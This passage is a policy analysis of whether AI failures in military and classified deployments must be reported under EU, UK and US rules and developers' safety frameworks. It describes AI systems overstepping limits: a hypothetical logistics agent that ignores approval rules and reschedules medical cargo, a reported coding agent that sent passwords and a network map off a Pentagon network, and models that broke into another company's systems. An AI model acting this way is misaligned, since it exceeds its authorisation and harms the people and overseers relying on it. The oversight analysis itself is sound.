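Under Article 78, the Commission and national authorities must protect the information they receive. The article covers trade secrets, national security interests and information classified under EU or national law. But it only governs how officials handle a report after they receive it, and does not authorise a developer to send them secrets. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A developer could not invoke this right by itself because it belongs to the state.

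The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

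Access to models may be the most useful of these powers after a classified failure. Without seeing any military records, the Commission could test whether the commercial model ignores approval rules. However, it would first need a reason to look for that fault.

### The plasma case in American and European hands

In the original case, neither the Pentagon nor the integrator has to report to the EU. Whether the developer does depends on which model failed. If European customers use the same model, the developer arguably has 10 days to report after learning of the model's part in the death. If the military used a separately trained government version that is not sold in Europe, the developer could argue that the Act does not cover it, although the version sold in Europe may have the same flaw.

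Even if the developer's engineer later learns of the death, the company cannot send the AI Office a full report without the agency's consent, because the US restricts giving classified information to foreign persons. The Pentagon's disclosure clause may also prevent the company from reporting the unclassified facts.

Article 55 has no equivalent of California's contract-conflict clause, so American secrecy law would not clearly excuse the developer under EU law. But a company that has to choose between an EU fine and exposing its staff to prison in the United States will presumably not report the incident, and the Commission would probably never find out about it.

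If the model instead runs on a classified network in an EU member state's defence ministry, and the patient is one of that country's soldiers, the ministry and the integrator are still exempt. The developer can now rely on the national security clause, so the legal case for a report is weaker than in the American version.

If the ministry wanted to inform the AI Office, however, it could do so more easily. Article 78 protects information classified under national law, and the Commission already has procedures and cleared staff for handling EU classified information. Any official who read the report would still need the right clearance and a need to know.

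The developer has no duty to report the near miss under either version because nobody was hurt. But reports under the Code must include relevant patterns from the developer's monitoring. If the same fault later killed someone, the developer might have to mention the near miss in its report on the death, provided it had heard about the near miss.

The forbidden use could be reportable in the American version, although the state laws do not require a report. A serious incident can occur without a malfunction. If the model ranked a wounded soldier last for evacuation and he died waiting, the developer might have to report the death even though the model did what the officer asked.

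### The United Kingdom

No UK statute specifically requires an AI developer to report a dangerous model failure, in either civilian or military use. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, relies on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand incident reports. The general regulations on reporting workplace deaths and injuries are also of little help, because they exempt members of the armed forces on duty.

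The Ministry of Defence has its own directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It makes senior officers responsible for AI across the department and requires project teams to assess and manage a system's risks throughout its life. Because it is internal policy, it binds suppliers only through their contracts. Whether a developer must tell the ministry about a fault, and how quickly, therefore depends largely on contract terms that the public may never see.

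Military units also have to report accidents and near misses through the ministry's ordinary safety system, and the Defence Accident Investigation Branch can investigate serious cases. In a British version of the near miss, the clerk who found the plasma missing could report it there, but she might call it a booking error because she would not know that a model had moved the shipment. These reports stay inside the ministry unless it decides to share them. A developer's employee who passed the details to an outsider could face up to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers damaging disclosures of defence information by government contractors.

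If the patient died, the facts might become public through an inquest. A coroner must investigate when the body of a service member who died violently abroad is brought back to England or Wales. If the investigation shows a risk of further deaths and the coroner believes that someone should act, the coroner must report this to a person or organisation with the power to act, which could include the developer. The recipient normally has 56 days to reply. But the coroner would first have to discover that a model had moved the plasma, and the ministry can ask to keep sensitive evidence out of the public hearing.

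## Reporting channels inside the federal government

A report that stays on US classified networks avoids most of the obstacles to reporting to authorities in California or Brussels. Its recipients can hold clearances and read the log itself, rather than only what an official has approved for release. The federal government has several channels for such reports, and some require reporting. But it built them mainly for leaks, accidents and unlawful conduct, and a model can give a false answer or exceed its authority without the incident clearly fitting any of these categories.

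| Channel | Trigger | Clock | Who reports to whom | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-incident clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Cyber incident affecting a contractor's unclassified system, protected defence information on it, or operationally critical support | 72 hours from discovery | Contractor to Defense Department | Most failures on classified systems |
| Industrial security rule (32 CFR Part 117) | Compromise of classified information, or cyber incident on a contractor's classified system | Promptly for a compromise, immediately for a cyber incident | Contractor to the department's security officials | Networks the agency runs itself; faults that expose nothing |
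| Mishap reporting | Unplanned event that causes injury, death or damage | Varies with service and severity | Unit to its service's safety office | Combat injuries; software causes nobody suspects |
| Civilian-harm reporting | Information that a US operation may have harmed civilians | No single deadline | Anyone to the responsible command | Harm to troops; near misses |
| Questionable intelligence activities | Intelligence work that may break a law, order or policy | Quarterly; immediately for the gravest matters | Personnel to oversight officials, then a presidential board | Honest mistakes; work outside intelligence |
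| Inspectors general | Complaint of wrongdoing, waste or danger | None for the person complaining | Anyone to an inspector general | Failures that nobody chooses to report |
| Notice to Congress | Significant intelligence failures, illegal intelligence activity, and listed military matters | Varies with the subject | Agency heads to committees | Most model errors outside intelligence |

### Leaks and intrusions

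Defence contracts that involve restricted unclassified information usually contain the 72-hour clause. According to IBTimes UK, it requires contractors to report a qualifying cyber incident that affects their systems, the defence information on them or their ability to provide "operationally critical support". They must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. After an AI failure, keeping these images might be as useful as the report, because an integrator could otherwise delete the relevant logs within weeks.

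The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system, or that have an actual or potential adverse effect on the system or its information. This definition does not require an intruder, and a compromise can include an unintentional disclosure or modification. In the plasma case, the model used a network to change a record without permission, which comes close to meeting the definition. But the contractor systems that the clause covers are unclassified by definition, and the plasma agent runs on a Secret network.

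The integrator might still have to report because of what its software does. Operationally critical support includes airlift and logistics that the government has designated as essential to forces in a contingency, and this part of the clause applies whether or not the system is classified. If the integrator's contract had that designation and the model's changes left the integrator unable to perform the work, it would arguably have to report within 72 hours of discovering the incident, though in the hypothetical it has had no reason to open its log. The developer is less likely to have a duty to report, because a prime contractor has to pass the clause on only to subcontractors that provide this kind of support or whose work involves the protected information.

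For classified systems, the industrial security rule applies instead. A contractor that confirms a loss or suspected compromise of classified information must promptly report it to the federal body that supervises its security. A cleared defence contractor must also immediately report a cyber incident on a classified system that it owns or operates. The report must describe the "technique or method" used, include a sample of any malicious software the contractor has isolated, and summarise the information at risk. An integrator would struggle to complete such a report for a model that misread its instructions. If the agency runs the network, as it does in the plasma case, the contractor may have no duty under this rule.

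The agency has procedures for its own networks. The Joint Staff's 2012 manual on handling cyber incidents sorts events into categories such as intrusions, malicious code and risky behaviour by authorised users. The last of these might cover someone who gave an agent too many permissions. Another category, "explained anomaly", is for suspicious events that turn out to be equipment malfunctions or false alarms. A security analyst who found that no one had attacked the plasma agent could reasonably close the case as an explained anomaly, and she would have done her job correctly even though nobody had asked why the model ignored an approval rule.

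The security channels are better suited to an agent that breaks into something. OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to attack it. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said afterwards that a similar federal incident could begin with authorised security testing. His example, in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), was an advanced AI that an agency uses to test its defences and that "goes sideways" into another system. The people who handle cyber incidents would find such a break-in familiar, even though the intruder would be the agency's own tool.

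### Claude Code on a Pentagon network

The Accenture case shows that the 72-hour duty can fail even when an AI incident resembles an ordinary leak. WIRED's Vittoria Elliott reported the case on 29 October 2026, relying on unnamed sources. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) describes WIRED's findings.

Several intelligence agencies use the unclassified system involved. The contractor wanted help writing code and setting up cloud servers, and gave the agent their own login, which let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent saved its code into the system on the contractor's behalf for about two months.

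The agent needed internet access for this work, and it appears to have used that access to send passwords and a network map to an outside website. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged the site as high risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. IBTimes UK says there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in this case. There was no indication that hackers had reached a classified system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026).

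Someone eventually found the connection and closed it. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports that, according to WIRED's sources, Accenture's staff did not treat the discovery as severe or urgent, and the company did not at first tell the government. According to WIRED, defence employees and contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of discovery.

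Accenture denies the allegations and says it "fully complied" with its legal and contractual obligations. It cites an investigation in its defence but did not say who carried it out. It also did not say whether it denies that the agent was connected and sent data, or only that this broke a rule. The Pentagon told WIRED that it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

Public information doesn't establish whether the 72-hour clause applied. If the sources are right, passwords left a protected system, which easily fits the definition of a cyber incident. It is less clear whether the clause covered that system. The clause covers systems that a contractor owns or operates, and this one ran on a Pentagon network. If Accenture operated the system for the government, the clause probably applied. If its contractor only wrote code there, the duty to report may have come from other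 contract terms or from the department's rules for network users.

Matt Triner, who founded the Washington IT consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that an incident like this was "absolutely one that would need to be reported", and that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the Defense Department, so its employees have a reason to rate a discovery as less urgent. A 72-hour limit does little if the people who discover an incident do not recognise it as one, or do not want to.

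Delay may matter more when an agent has been writing code. Teams often test tools on the unclassified network before moving them to classified ones, and Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, warned that code could "operate completely normally" on the unclassified network and do something malicious on a classified one. There is no evidence that this happened. But the department would want to inspect two months of an unauthorised agent's code before anyone moved that code to a Secret network, and it could do so only if someone reported the agent.

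When asked about the case, Anthropic pointed WIRED to its usage policy, which tells users not to bypass security controls without authorisation. Because the contractor used a personal account, the company may have had a better record of this agent's behaviour than it could have had of Claude on a classified network. However, the 72-hour clause binds companies through their defence contracts, and a personal subscription is not a defence contract, so the clause would not have required Anthropic to tell the Pentagon even if its staff had noticed the agent's behaviour.

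### Accidents, civilian deaths and intelligence oversight

The plasma case looks more like an accident than a leak. The military defines a mishap broadly, as an unplanned event that injures its people or damages property, and the most serious category includes deaths. Safety investigators look for causes so that the military can prevent similar mishaps, which is also what an AI engineer would want from an investigation. But the definition excludes injuries from direct enemy action. If enemy fire wounded the patient, his unit may record a combat death, and a safety office may never learn about the missing plasma.

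The military's medical system has its own programme for reporting errors and near misses in patient care, and the clinic could use it to report that it had run out of plasma. The reviewers would work backwards from the shortage, but they might stop at the late flight, since the supply officer believes a colleague moved the shipment. Even if they reached the integrator's log, confidentiality protections would make it harder to pass the findings to a developer. A federal statute makes medical quality reviews confidential, and mishap investigators can also promise witnesses confidentiality. Both protections encourage people to admit mistakes.

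A 2023 Defense Department instruction requires commands to assess reports that US operations harmed civilians, including reports from journalists and aid groups. Nobody has to show that an operation was illegal, so this channel would cover the hypothetical strike on a building that a model ranked highly because of an old database entry. But the assessors mainly need to establish whether a US operation harmed civilians, which they can do without learning how the building got onto the list. News organisations also reported in 2025 that the department planned to close the offices set up to support this work, so the assessors may have less help than originally planned.

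Intelligence work has stricter oversight. Under a 2017 directive, defence personnel must report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning one that may violate the law, an executive order or the policies governing it. Oversight officials pass the reports up every quarter, and the serious ones eventually reach the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president. Using a model to search Americans' communications without authority would clearly have to be reported, but an analyst who passed on a model's false answer in good faith might have broken no rule, especially if there was no rule on how to check it.

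The directive's second category covers "significant or highly sensitive" matters, which people must report immediately. These include events that could damage foreign relations or attract hostile press coverage, even if nobody broke a rule. The false report about the Chinese ship seems to fit. So this channel covers AI errors that involve no misconduct, but only when the consequences are embarrassing or dangerous enough. If the same chatbot misidentified fifty cargoes and nobody tried to board the ships, no one would have to report the errors.

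### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, can look into almost any of these failures. The Defense Department's hotline accepts complaints from anyone and has separate arrangements for classified ones. In the plasma case, the hotline may be the engineer's best option if the agency's managers ignore her. She could describe what she saw without taking classified information off the proper systems, and an investigator could then obtain records from the integrator and the medical command.

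Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals for telling an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials about gross mismanagement of a contract or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not protect someone who gives classified details to a person without clearance, and different rules apply to contractors working for intelligence agencies. An agent that reschedules medical cargo without approval plausibly qualifies as such a danger, but the engineer might hesitate to report it because she does not know whether anyone was harmed.

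This channel is weak because it depends on someone deciding to use it. Contractors have a separate duty to disclose evidence of fraud and some related crimes to the inspector general, but that duty does not cover a product that simply fails. The secretary of defence can also stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, although Congress would then be notified.

Employees and contractors of some intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, even if nothing illegal occurred, so a model that repeatedly invented intercepted conversations could qualify. Logistics is not an intelligence activity, so this channel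 would not cover a model that repeatedly rebooked plasma.

Agencies must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", which includes telling them about significant intelligence failures. The duty has no deadline in days, and the agency judges which failures are significant. But it does in effect cover false answers from an AI system, because it depends on the quality of the intelligence, regardless of how the error arose.

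The defence committees receive notices on a longer list of narrower subjects. For example, the secretary must notify them within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations. A provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also requires the department to tell them within 30 days if it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). None of these notices would alert the committees to a supply agent that broke its instructions. If they heard about the case another way, they could demand a briefing, and their cleared staff could read the log.

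### The president's rules for AI in national security

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with a companion framework for agencies that use AI in national security systems. The framework banned some uses and required tests and continued monitoring for others designated as high-impact. It also directed agencies to set up processes for reporting and investigating misuse. It did not require agencies to tell a developer that its model had failed.

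President Trump replaced these rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. An agency may still follow procedures that it wrote under the framework, though the presidential instruction behind them has been rescinded.

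The new memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements", within 90 days, or by 3 September. It assigned the work to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these networks. The policy had to be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, which require monitoring of high-impact AI. The memorandum does not specify which failures agencies must report, who should receive the reports or whether the policy must be public. The "reporting requirements" could range from urgent incident notices to an annual count of the models in use.

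The drafters seem to have had malfunctions in mind, because their definition of "AI incident response" covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks, and includes detecting and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation". This is broad enough to include a model that ignores an approval rule. But in the public text the term appears only in the list of definitions, not in any instruction. It may be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex that the memorandum also ordered may use it. If the annex does create a duty to report AI incidents, a developer's uncleared staff might not be allowed to know that the duty exists.

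The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a developer could not quietly repair the plasma agent. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that AI should be reliable and controllable. A developer that reported repeated failures might reasonably worry that officials would apply this provision to it, though the provision is probably aimed at companies that restrict how the government uses their models.

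### Defense Department policy

The department's best-known AI rule is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It mainly concerns design, testing and approval. It does not apply to an unarmed logistics agent, and a language model that ranks targets for a human to approve is at best a borderline case.

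Trump's memorandum ordered an update to this directive by the same September deadline. The update was still pending in the summer, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it. Since fiscal 2024 the law has required the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public sees little of it.

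For other AI systems, the department currently prioritises speed. Its January 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to Kane and Chaudhry, can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. The board might therefore be able to waive a reporting rule in the department's own contract policy, but it could not waive one that Congress wrote into law, so the annual defence bills are particularly important.

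### The defence authorisation acts

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Section 1533 requires the defence department to have a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a specialised agent on one command's network might not qualify. Section 1535 created a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including its risks, with a report due in January 2027. Section 1512 concerns security threats to AI, and the department had to report on its policies by 31 August 2026, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

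None of these provisions appears to require anyone to report individual AI failures. As of June 2026, no federal programme comprehensively tracked AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

That gap may close in the fiscal 2027 act. A House subcommittee proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in May, in Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

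- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or realistic conditions
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

An incident need not involve an intruder, injury or illegal act to qualify, and the last item covers near misses. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report incidents in good faith through a protected process with safeguards for classified information. For certain incidents, the department would need a corrective action plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The defence committees would receive annual unclassified reports from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

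The department could not punish someone who files a report "on the basis of that report alone", but Wiley's lawyers note that this may protect contractors less than they hope. If the report revealed that the developer had skipped a promised test, the department could presumably act on the skipped test. The lawyers also found it unclear who would be required to report. A programme that accepts reports without requiring them would depend on volunteers, as the inspector general's hotline does.

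The House passed the bill containing the programme by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, with Democrats citing military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate committee's version would build a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents, but the provisions it describes do not include an incident programme. The programme will become law only if both chambers accept it in a final bill.

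Another part of the House bill would require the department to extend its autonomous-weapons policies to AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about the use of force. The new policies would have to make such systems auditable and traceable. If that requirement worked, investigators of a strike planned in Maven would be more likely to find the inputs needed to test the model's role.

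Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a separate Senate bill, S. 5601, on 29 September. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as creating new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. These are companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI, and that have either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The bill could therefore cover integrators as well as developers.

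*Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the bill would give AI suppliers 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that presents "an acute national security risk", and give the Pentagon seven days to tell the armed services committees. Most of the bill concerns spies, insider threats and stolen model weights, but the 72-hour duty is broader. It might cover a developer's discovery that its model ignores approval rules, if the military was using that model for something critical. However, developers can report only what they know, and the agency usually knows more than the developer about a failure in a classified deployment.

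### Does anyone have to tell the developer?

None of the public rules described here clearly requires an agency to tell a developer that its model failed. The 72-hour clause allows the department to share a contractor's incident report with outsiders who can help to diagnose or fix the problem, but does not require it to do so. The House programme's published definitions, protections and reports to Congress include no such duty either. Wiley's lawyers say the programme would emphasise spreading the lessons of incidents. That might eventually help a developer, though a general lesson about "agents and approvals" would be much less useful than the log.

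The House bill might indirectly make the agency contact the developer. If the department had to confirm a fix before using a model again, and the fix required retraining, someone would have to explain the fault to the people who could retrain the model. An agency could avoid this by removing the model's permission to change orders or by switching to a competitor's model. Either step would protect patients on that network, but all of the developer's other customers would still have the fault.

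An agency may voluntarily tell the developer about a fault, since the agency pays for the model and wants it to work. A cleared engineer with a need to know can lawfully receive the details. A contract could also require the agency to notify the developer. Without that requirement, the person who finds the fault has to think of telling the developer, know whom to contact and get permission.

### The plasma case in federal hands

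These channels cover some model failures that involve no intruder. The definition of a cyber incident can include an accidental change, accident investigations do not require an attacker, and intelligence committees should hear about serious false answers. But each channel depends on a consequence, such as a leak, an injury or an intelligence failure, and people can report that consequence correctly without mentioning the model.

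In the original case, the medical command has a death and a shortage to report, and both may go through medical or safety channels. The integrator arguably has a cyber incident to report if the government designated its work as critical, but it has not looked for one. The engineer knows what the model did but has no clear duty to tell the government, beyond whatever her company's contract says. She is allowed to tell the agency's responsible officials, and she should, because this is the only disclosure that carries almost no legal risk. Someone would still have to connect her report with the death for the agency to understand the case.

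Almost no reports are mandatory in the near miss, because it lacks the consequences that would trigger them. The clerk could report the missing plasma as a hazard, and the engineer could call the hotline, but neither would have to. The House programme would make the biggest difference here, because the model operated outside its guardrails and could foreseeably have caused a death. But the clerk would still have to learn that a model moved the shipment before she could report an AI incident.

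The forbidden use fits these channels least well. If department policy required a human to decide which of the wounded got places on a flight, an officer who left the choice to the model broke that policy, and anyone who knew could complain to the inspector general. The intelligence channel would not apply, because evacuating casualties is not intelligence work. If department policy allowed the officer to leave the choice to the model, the use violated only the developer's usage policy. The House bill refers to "approved" guardrails without specifying who approves them, and the department would presumably count only its own guardrails, not the developer's. The officer's commander could then review the episode, find that the model had performed as intended, and have nothing to report.

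## Developers' frameworks and voluntary disclosure

A developer may have promised to report an incident even where no statute or government rule requires it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a frontier AI framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. These frameworks mostly cover what happens before release, such as which tests a model must take and which safeguards a worrying result would trigger. They contain much less about what the company will tell outsiders after a model fails in use.

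### What the five developers have promised

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at each of the five companies and found none. It did find two promises to inform a government, but both depended on a model's capabilities, not on an incident having occurred. Anthropic had promised, in a policy it has since rewritten, to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's ASL-2 security standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards.

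California's SB 53 took effect a few weeks later. The law's text in AGORA requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company can comply by describing its internal procedure, without promising to tell the public anything. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

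The table covers Anthropic's 2026 policy and the four other companies' 2025 documents. Those companies may have since added promises to comply with SB 53, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

| Developer and document | Explicit promises | Explicit exceptions | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Publish a risk report every three to six months; investigate staff reports that it broke the policy | National security restrictions, export controls, contracts, trade secrets, public safety, privacy | Publishing individual incidents; whether government versions must be covered |
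| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Publish test results and information on safeguards for major releases | May redact or summarise, for example to protect safety or intellectual property | Reporting incidents to outsiders; government versions |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Aims to tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | Only where sharing would help make frontier AI safer | Reporting incidents; government versions |
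| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | None on incidents or on notifying governments | None needed without a reporting promise | Reporting incidents; government versions |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Notify law enforcement of an imminent, significantly harmful event; review the event afterwards | May redact for public safety, national security or intellectual property | Deadlines; less urgent incidents; government versions |

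None of these documents expressly excludes models made for government. A framework that covers a company's frontier models without qualification presumably covers government versions too. OpenAI's framework also applies when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, which could include moving it to a classified network with different safeguards. But a company can follow its framework on such a network only to the extent that it can monitor what happens there.

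xAI's promise is the closest to an incident report. If the agent in the plasma case was about to delay shipments to other clinics, the company might have to warn law enforcement. Secrecy rules could accommodate that, because the military services have criminal investigators with clearances. The promise seems to be aimed at much larger disasters, however, and after the shipments had arrived there would be no imminent event to report.

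OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has formal plans for AI safety incidents and can rapidly roll back its deployments worldwide to an earlier version of a model. It rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after an update made the model flatter its users. On a classified network, a rollback would probably need the government's approval under the presidential memorandum of June 2026. The company would have to explain its reasons to the agency, so the agency would learn of the fault, but nobody outside the government would.

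Several companies also publish reports on people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. To write such reports, a developer must be able to examine suspicious accounts. The reports are usually about criminals and foreign governments, but a developer that found an American officer using its model to choose which of the wounded to evacuate would be reporting on its own customer.

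### Claude Gov in Anthropic's risk reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), risk reports must cover every publicly deployed model and certain powerful models that the company uses internally. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov, so it does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic may include other models voluntarily, but doing so does not extend its commitments, so it could probably leave Claude Gov out of a report without breaking its policy.

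Anthropic included Claude Gov in its first report, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The report describes the main government model as a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lightly retrained to refuse fewer requests in classified settings. An automated test found that the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some for which Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. The test found little or no change in deception or sabotage, and Anthropic saw no specific reason to worry about sabotage by the model.

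The assessment is useful evidence about a model that few outsiders can examine. But Anthropic called it lightweight, and it relied only on the model's behavior in simulated situations. It cannot show how often analysts on a Secret network received a false answer, or whether an agent ignored an approval rule there.

The February report also considers whether a model could sabotage government decisions by shaping what officials read. Anthropic thought this unlikely but acknowledged that its "limited visibility into government use" made realistic testing harder. It was partly reassured by its belief that governments adopt new technology cautiously, though the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models is hard to reconcile with that belief.

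Anthropic listed events that would cast doubt on its conclusions, including credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed was letting any language model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. Claude's reported role in ranking targets in Iran looks like such evidence, though Anthropic would need the Pentagon's records to learn how much officers relied on Claude.

Incidents can change Anthropic's published risk ratings. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. A classified incident might justify the same change, but the people who write the rating may never hear about it. If they did, and changed the rating without explanation, the change could reveal that an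 incident had occurred.

Anthropic can also miss a problem on systems it can inspect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could correct the omission because it had the records.

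#### Redactions and outside reviewers

Anthropic may redact its public reports to comply with national security restrictions or contracts. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists, to try to justify it briefly, and to give the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Those employees could not lawfully receive details of a classified failure unless they all had clearances and a need to know, so Anthropic would have to leave those details out of even the unredacted report. The public version might then omit the incident without containing any redaction to disclose.

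Outside review would not solve this, because Anthropic can still withhold what the law forbids it to share, even though external reviewers receive versions without most of the redactions. Review is required only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

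METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research. It concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. A reviewer could criticise the February section on government use in the same way, but could not check it against classified records without the agency's help. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

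The plasma failure might not belong in a risk report anyway. In this policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and one death is far below that. The fault would be relevant if it suggested that future models might escape human control, but Anthropic has not promised to list every fault that might suggest this.

### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

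All five companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks, explain how they would stay below them, and be publicly transparent about how they did this. The transparency commitment applies "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit. Companies should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

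The commitments do not mention classified information or require companies to disclose individual incidents. A company could reasonably withhold the details of the plasma case because they would help an enemy. Once the military had fixed its own copy, the company would find it harder to justify withholding the general flaw on that ground, since hospitals would be safer if they knew about it.

An American developer's home government is the US government, which includes the agency that runs the classified network. Telling that agency might therefore satisfy the wording without informing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The developer could not send that office the log without the agency's permission, but it could send the test with the invented grocery distributor if the result was unclassified and the contract allowed it.

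A developer might also warn its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members had signed an agreement to share information. The Future of Life Institute lists the three subjects it covers:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws that could compromise AI safety or security
- unauthorised access to frontier models, or manipulation of them
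- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

A model's tendency to override approval rules when two bookings conflict could count as an exploitable flaw, especially if someone could create the conflict on purpose. A warning about it would be valuable to developers whose agents also work on military logistics. But the Institute found it unclear how exactly the agreement is used, and the agreement narrowly targets national security and public safety risks, including weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so an ordinary reliability fault might not seem serious enough.

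The Pentagon's disclosure clause and the limits on sharing with foreign nationals also apply to warnings sent through the forum. The Institute found no public evidence that xAI, whose models the Pentagon also uses, systematically shares information about model failures with other companies. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its formal members, which could eventually help close that gap.

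### How California makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. As Kodama and Chen explain, this makes the company's own commitments legally binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to publish a summary of every serious failure within 30 days, California's attorney general could sue it for missing the deadline, even if the failure was not a critical safety incident.

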